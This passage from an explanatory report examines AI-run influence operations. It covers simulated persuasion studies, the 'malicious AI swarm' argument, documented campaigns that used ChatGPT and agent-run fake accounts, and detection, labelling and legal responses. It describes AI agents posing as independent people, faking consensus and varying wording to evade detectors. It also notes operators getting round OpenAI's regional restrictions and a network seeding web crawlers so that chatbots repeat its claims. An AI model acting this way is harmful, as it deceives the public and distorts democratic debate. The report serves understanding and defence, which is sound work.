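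A cascade model can represent the relays but not the reversals, and 58% of the GPT-4o agents in the two-sided runs started neutral and then wavered between the sides. Message counting fits the two-sided runs better, since more messages from one side went with more movement towards it. It fits the one-sided runs badly, because agents who saw more of the persuader's posts did not move further. This may be because the researchers gave higher starting beliefs to agents closer to the persuader in the network, so the beliefs of the agents likely to see the most posts had the least room to rise.

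Only about 0.2% of the agents' messages explicitly reversed a position, and 12% softened one. A source that judged its progress from replies alone would miss much of the change in their beliefs.

### A simulated campaign with 1,000 accounts

Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated a whole campaign, from studying the audience to adjusting the message. In each main run, 1,000 coordinated AI accounts tried to influence 10,000 simulated civilians on a social media platform. The civilians' opinions ran from 0 to 10. When a civilian saw a relevant post, their opinion changed by

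change = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ.

p is how persuasive the post is, τ is the civilian's trust in the post's source, and u is how strongly the civilian responds to posts. The repetition weight r shrinks when the civilian sees the same post again, λ sets the general speed of change, and d is the direction the post pushes. γ is the confidence value a language model outputs when it assesses the post.

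Under averaging, people move further when a message is further from their own view. In this formula the distance makes no difference, and no inner opinion pulls people back afterwards. Message counting gives diminishing returns to every new message, but here only repeats of the same post lose force. Suppose a new post moves someone by 0.01, and each repeat has half the effect of the one before, down to a minimum of 0.001. Seeing one post ten times moves the person by about 0.025, but seeing ten reworded versions moves them by 0.1. Under this formula, campaigns therefore have an advantage if they can produce endless variations, which language models do well.

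Olejnik and colleagues compared 13 pairs of runs, with and without campaign accounts. One campaign raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 each, and another lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34. On a scale from 0 to 100, these shifts are only 1.3 and 3.4 points, even though there was one campaign account for every ten civilians. A run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign accounts showed that the software works at that size, but it can't be used to measure the campaign's effect because there was no matching run without a campaign.

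A fixed formula turns posts into opinions, so the results show what that formula implies when AI accounts supply the posts. The researchers say they have not estimated real-world persuasion.

### Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

The main objection to all three studies is that nobody has compared their agents' behaviour with that of real people facing the same pressure. *Belief Cascades* includes no comparison with human data, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert make no claims about humans. The thresholds of Gemini and GPT-4o-mini differ so much that they cannot both be accurate for the same population, and newer models may respond differently again. A lack of validation against human behaviour is common in this field, according to a review by Larooij and Törnberg cited in *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues, 2026), and researchers often judge simulations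 by whether they look believable.

Berjawi and colleagues reply most directly. They copied two real Twitter networks, one about COVID-19 and one about the 2020 US election, and gave each agent traits taken from a real user's posts and position in the network. They then compared the agents' opinions over time with the users'. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average error was 0.150 for COVID-19 and 0.121 for the election, less than half that of the best classical model they tried.

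This is progress, but they measured opinion by the sentiment of tweets, and someone can write an angry tweet in support of a policy. The users' traits contributed most to the accuracy, so much of the accuracy may come from knowing how each person usually posts. The error for an individual is also three to four times the lasting effect of an AI conversation in the 2026 experiments, though errors may partly cancel out across a population. Above all, predicting how a discussion develops on its own does not show that the agents would respond to a new campaign as people would. Researchers could test this by checking whether simulated people reproduce field-experiment results that the language model had no access to.

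Another reply is that language-model agents are worth studying for their own sake. AI agents increasingly exchange information and make decisions together, and a persuader could influence them too. Work by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert and *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* provide direct evidence about such systems, at least for the models they tested. Olejnik and colleagues argue that simulation helps make assumptions explicit and prepare defences. Simulation is reasonable for these purposes as long as nobody treats the size of a simulated effect as a forecast.

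The classical models have had little testing on real data either. But averaging has passed some tests in small groups, and its assumptions are easy to inspect, whereas a language model's responses depend on training that outsiders cannot see.

### The argument about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that the greater danger comes from many AI accounts working together. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

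- The agents keep lasting identities and memories.
- They work towards shared goals while varying what they say and how they say it.
- They adapt in real time to platforms and people's responses.
- They need little human oversight.
- They can operate across several platforms.

Three of the paper's authors, including Schroeder, later worked on IO Factory.

Parts of the paper's argument rest on experiments showing that language models can change people's beliefs in conversation, and that people have rated falsehoods written by AI as more human-like than those written by people. The paper also cites work on how groups of AI agents can form shared norms without central control, and it uses the Russian accounts of 2016 to show the limits of human-run campaigns.

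The paper's claims that swarms could harm democracy are forecasts based on these findings, and it calls them "conditional claims". It predicts that swarms could run millions of small tests on their audiences, stay in communities for years and harass critics until they withdraw from public life. In the most extreme case, swarms would spread so much doubt about courts and electoral commissions that people would accept postponed elections.

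A central forecast is that swarms will create a false consensus. If many accounts seem independent, people may give weight to each, as the high street residents did when ten accounts raised the average to 0.7. Schroeder and colleagues say that people update their opinions more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence. The school experiments by Paluck and colleagues suggest that a few visible people can change what others see as normal. But in the persuasion experiments, providing facts changed opinions most. None of those experiments exposed participants to many AI accounts at once, so the effect of a false consensus could be larger or smaller than that of a single chatbot.

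The evidence for tailored messages is weaker than the researchers suggest, since personal information added less than half a point in the 2025 experiments. But the researchers have in mind messages adapted to the language and culture of a whole community, which those experiments did not test.

Adaptation has better support, because training on earlier conversations made some models more persuasive. However, that training used surveys that measured how much each conversation had changed people's opinions. A swarm would mostly have likes, shares and replies to learn from, and if it optimised for those, it might learn to attract attention without changing anyone's mind.

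A swarm would also need an audience. In the 2026 experiments on political issues, participants were paid and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that these conditions would be hard to reproduce elsewhere, and that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

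## AI-run campaigns found in use, and the responses to them

Covert campaigns already use language models, but people still run most of the ones that investigators have documented. Reports on these campaigns often combine three different measures. Volume is how much a campaign produces, such as posts or accounts. Reach is how many real people see that material. Belief change is the difference between what those people think and what they would have thought without the campaign. Measuring it requires a comparison group, which none of the investigations described here had.

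Many investigators rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. It runs from 1 to 6 and records how far material has spread, from a single platform at the bottom to news media and prominent people higher up. A high rating is evidence of reach, but not of persuasion.

### False institutes and false bylines

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns that hid behind invented organisations and journalists. The first, from Russia, mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators appeared to control the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees did much of the centre's research, apparently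 without knowing that they worked for a Russian operation.

Besides producing some forged documents and scripts for fake recordings with ChatGPT, the operators used it mainly to write reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In those reports they claimed to have sent Peruvian schools a fake official email about events that would refer to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI rated the operation 5, the first of its cases to reach that level. But some of the successes the operators claimed were not their work, so their reports are poor evidence of impact.

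The second campaign came from Iran and used seven fake journalists to offer editors articles about the conflict between the US and Iran. ChatGPT polished the articles and drafted the pitches. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though that figure doesn't show how many people read the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2.

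OpenAI has seen the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed. Those that get into real media tend to reach more people than those that rely on fake accounts. In terms of the averaging models, this may be because readers already give an established outlet some influence weight, whereas a new account has to earn it.

The operators of the International Burke Institute tried to make it look authoritative. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, describes a website that claimed to be an Israeli "expert community" and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia. Of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from other publications. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the articles, replies to real users on Substack, and German posts criticising Ukraine and the EU, but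 they did not use it to write the articles themselves. Typical posts got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of category 3.

The institute disputed press coverage of these findings in an unsigned statement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* notes that at least three current and former council experts appeared on the institute's website but had never heard of the institute.

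### Agents that run their own accounts

A New York Times investigation in September 2026 described campaigns closer to an AI swarm. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, they used AI agents to operate thousands of fake accounts on platforms including Facebook, X and TikTok. US officials said this was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. US intelligence agencies and security experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms.

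One of the firms, IntelEye, reportedly ran about 1,000 accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before an Israeli election. Its co-founder Maor Sellek denied that it runs influence campaigns and said the work was defensive research. He said that only about 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts the firm had bought worked, and that the agents' comments did little to raise engagement. A firm accused of manipulation has an interest in saying this, but the number of accounts measures volume and doesn't show whether they changed anyone's opinion.

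Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper on the risks in Africa, found no clear evidence in October that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. The two findings are compatible, because the paper reserves the term "swarm" for agents that keep lasting roles or identities, divide up tasks and adapt, and an agent can open accounts and post from them without doing all of that. The researchers describe the components as available and improving, and expect mixed teams to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and credibility, and AI supplying translation and endless variations of a message.

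### What is known about their effects

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta concludes that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether these campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question. The Africa paper gives some support for the claim about quantity and quality. It cites a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, with no loss of credibility detected in a survey experiment. On public opinion, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro argued in a talk summarised in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025) that people often overstate the impact of such campaigns. Shapiro saw little evidence of major effects, or of language models amplifying propaganda. The talk predates the 2026 cases, but none of them provides the missing evidence.

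The best measurement of reach comes from Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracked 11 invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 (interview in Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*). The stories accused him of corruption, with supposed luxuries such as a yacht or his wife's Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together before, so the researchers could count posts containing both words and attribute the increase to the story. On average, a story accounted for 8% of all posts about Zelensky on X in the week after it appeared.

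That is a large share for a fabrication. It includes posts by people who repeated the Cartier story without knowing where it came from, after influencers working for the campaign had introduced it. But a post debunking the story also contains the word "Cartier", so the count alone doesn't separate believers from critics.

The message-count model described earlier gives a rough idea of how far an 8% share could shift opinions. Suppose someone's feed is evenly split on Zelensky, and 8% of it is then replaced by a hostile story that they always believe. If the story kept that share indefinitely, their opinion would settle at 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.46 instead of 0.5, but a week at that share would shift it less.

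Linvill argues that changing the conversation is the campaign's real aim, because policymakers may mistake what people discuss for what they believe. The Africa paper describes a similar risk. About 36% of people in the region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, but those users include many of the journalists, officials and politicians who set the national agenda. A false consensus online could therefore affect policy without changing the average opinion.

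Chatbots may also relay a campaign's claims. In October 2026, a fake video linked to Russia accused James Talarico, a US Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. In their earlier paper on swarms, Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some campaigns try to get chatbots to repeat their claims. They cite the pro-Russian "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect them. If people trust a chatbot more than an unknown account, a claim has a higher influence weight when it comes from the chatbot.

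### What a response can change

In the high street example, ten fake accounts that always express 1, each with a weight of 0.1, raise the average opinion from 0.4 to 0.7. Let n be the number of accounts, w the weight residents give each one, c the weight they give their inner opinions, and b the total weight of a counter-campaign that always expresses 0. Adding up everyone's equations gives

average opinion = (0.4c + nw) / (c + nw + b).

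| Response | Change in the model | Average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| None | n = 10, w = 0.1, c = 1, b = 0 | 0.70 |
| Remove half the accounts | n = 5 | 0.60 |
| Label them, halving their weight | w = 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Warn people, so that they trust their own view more | c = 2 | 0.60 |
| Send counter-messages of equal total weight | b = 1 | 0.47 |

The first three responses have the same effect because only the ratio of nw to c matters. The assumed sizes are arbitrary, though, and halving an account's weight may be much harder than deleting it.

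### Finding and limiting fake accounts

Removing accounts reduces the number of fixed nodes, which weakens a campaign if each account adds influence of its own. But if residents divide a fixed amount of attention among all the accounts they see, deleting nine of ten changes nothing, because the last one gets the attention the other nine had. Takedown figures aren't enough to tell which case applies. X has removed a network of 200,000 accounts, according to Jackson and Hendrix, but that number measures volume, as a count of posts does.

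Detectors usually look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence. Schroeder and colleagues warn that language models can vary their wording and timing enough to avoid detection, and that genuine grassroots movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts. When fake accounts are rare, even a detector that seldom flags real users can flag more real accounts than fake ones. If 1,000 of a million accounts are fake, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of real users will flag 900 fake accounts and 9,990 real ones.

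The paper proposes continuous monitoring, with public audits, to detect coordination between accounts rather than judge whether what they say is true. The goal is to make campaigns more expensive, since attackers will probably keep adapting. According to the paper, platforms are unlikely to do this voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

Limits on opening accounts work earlier, by raising the price of each fixed node. If platform checks disabled the 9,000 accounts that IntelEye could not use, the checks were quite effective, but the other 1,000 accounts still got through. Neither approach does much about a false institute or an article that an editor has accepted.

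Outside investigators can find campaigns that platforms miss, but the US has cut back this work. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) uses X's removal of a Chinese bot network to argue that the US has dismantled defences it still needs, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center.

### Labels, warnings and counter-messages

A label is meant to lower an account's weight. Schroeder and colleagues suggest optional "AI shields" that would mark posts likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them, though a swarm could try to get its opponents labelled instead.

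People can be persuaded by a message even when they know it comes from an AI. In the election experiments published in *Nature*, the chatbot changed participants' opinions even though they knew it would try to persuade them. Labels and provenance records, which show how content was made, also miss much of the material in the documented campaigns. The Burke Institute copied the work of human academics, and the Social Research Center published its employees' own work. Readers needed to know who was behind these organisations, and an accurate label saying "written by a person" might have made them more trusting.

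Warning people about a campaign beforehand should make them more stubborn towards it. *The Insiders Know How Covert Foreign Malign Influence Works. You Should Too* (Kedian, 2026) argues that explaining the methods of covert foreign influence to Americans should be part of national defence. Nobody compared warned and unwarned audiences in the documented campaigns, so the effect of warnings there is untested.

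A badly aimed warning could also do harm. If the high street residents respond by trusting everyone less, including one another, the gap between A and C widens from 0.3 to 0.4 even without a campaign. A good warning has to lower the weight people give the covert source without changing the weight they give their friends. Schroeder and colleagues add that some campaigns may welcome exposure, since the suspicion that anyone could be a bot is itself divisive.

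In the model, counter-messages add a fixed node with an opposing opinion. In the example above, restoring the average to 0.4 takes a counter-campaign with 1.5 times the accounts' total weight. The Russian campaign in Latin America prompted fact-checks and official denials, but nobody measured whether they reached the people who had heard the false claims. The Africa paper warns that once a rumour spreads to radio or conversation, online corrections may not reach the people who hear it there.

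Defenders could run swarms of their own. Schroeder and colleagues doubt the contest would be equal, because platforms reward outrage and honest campaigners can't impersonate others.

### What AI companies can do

A ban takes away a campaign's writing tool but leaves its accounts and websites in place. The Burke Institute's website was still publishing in early September, more than a week after OpenAI exposed it. Bans also don't keep determined operators out for long. Both campaigns in the October report used VPNs to get around OpenAI's regional restrictions on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that the company had reported a year earlier and whose operators also used other companies' AI tools. Companies can't cut off a source that runs an open model on its own computers.

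Monitoring may be more useful than the bans. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, points out that the operators wrote internal reports with ChatGPT, which gave investigators an unusual view of the campaign. OpenAI also passed information on the Burke Institute to Meta, which then acted against related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis, wants all AI companies to publish regular threat reports, as social media companies do.

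Such reports call for some caution, because a company chooses what to disclose and may have a stake in the subject. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described accounts, probably from China, that posted about US data centres and tariffs. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI, which wants to build data centres, is not neutral on the issue. But OpenAI did not exaggerate the threat in this case, as it rated the campaigns 1 and 2 and did not blame them for Americans' opposition to data centres.

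### What the law covers

US law mostly deals with foreign operators after they have acted. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) describes cases brought under sanctions, money-laundering and foreign-agent laws, and calls this enforcement reactive. California and several other states require automated accounts to identify themselves. Disclosure would lower an account's weight if the operator complied, but covert operators have good reason not to.

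The EU puts more of the duty on platforms. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including risks from fake accounts. The EU's AI Act requires publishers to disclose deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, and this exemption might cover articles like the Iranian ones. In the UK, the National Security Act 2023 made foreign interference a criminal offence, and the offence covers misrepresentation on behalf of a foreign power.

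Laws against foreign interference do not cover domestic campaigns. Shapiro reports that most states now aim their online influence efforts at their own populations, and Schroeder and colleagues note that politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information. Politicians may therefore be reluctant to restrict these methods, or may use new rules against their opponents.

### When steering becomes manipulation

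Health campaigns use the same mathematics as covert ones. In a trial in Haryana, Banerjee and colleagues looked for the villagers best placed to spread news of vaccination camps, and a propagandist would want the same people. The trial wasn't manipulative, so choosing people for their influence can't be what makes a campaign manipulative.

Concealment is a better candidate for what makes a campaign wrong. People decide how much weight to give a speaker partly by who the speaker is and what they want. An Iranian operator who poses as an independent journalist gets weight that readers might have refused if they had known who was writing. This can be wrong even when every sentence in the article is true. The vaccination reminders, unlike the fake journalist's articles, would still be useful if everyone knew who had organised them and why those six villagers had been chosen.

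A source can also deceive people about how many speakers there are. Ten accounts run by one source may each express a defensible opinion, but together they give the false impression that ten people hold it. The school experiment by Paluck and colleagues also changed what students thought their peers believed, but it did so through real students taking a public stand rather than through fake accounts.

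Consent is harder to apply in a network because a source can ask its seeds for permission, but not everyone they will later talk to. At most, it can leave those people able to recognise the message for what it is and ignore it. A villager in Honduras could decline a ticket for chlorine, but users can't refuse to have some of their friends' posts hidden if the platform does it secretly, even though it has told no lie.

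All three are matters of degree, and ordinary advertising and politics involve some of each. The AI Act sets a fairly high threshold. It prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A campaign that shifts many people's opinions slightly might escape the ban because no single person is harmed much.

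A good purpose doesn't by itself justify such a campaign either. A health ministry that invented mothers to praise a vaccine would be deceiving people about who supports it, and could damage trust in real advice if anyone found out. If IntelEye's explanation is true, it ran its agents to research how to detect fake accounts. That research may be worth doing, but the people who read the agents' comments hadn't agreed to take part and couldn't have known they were in an experiment.
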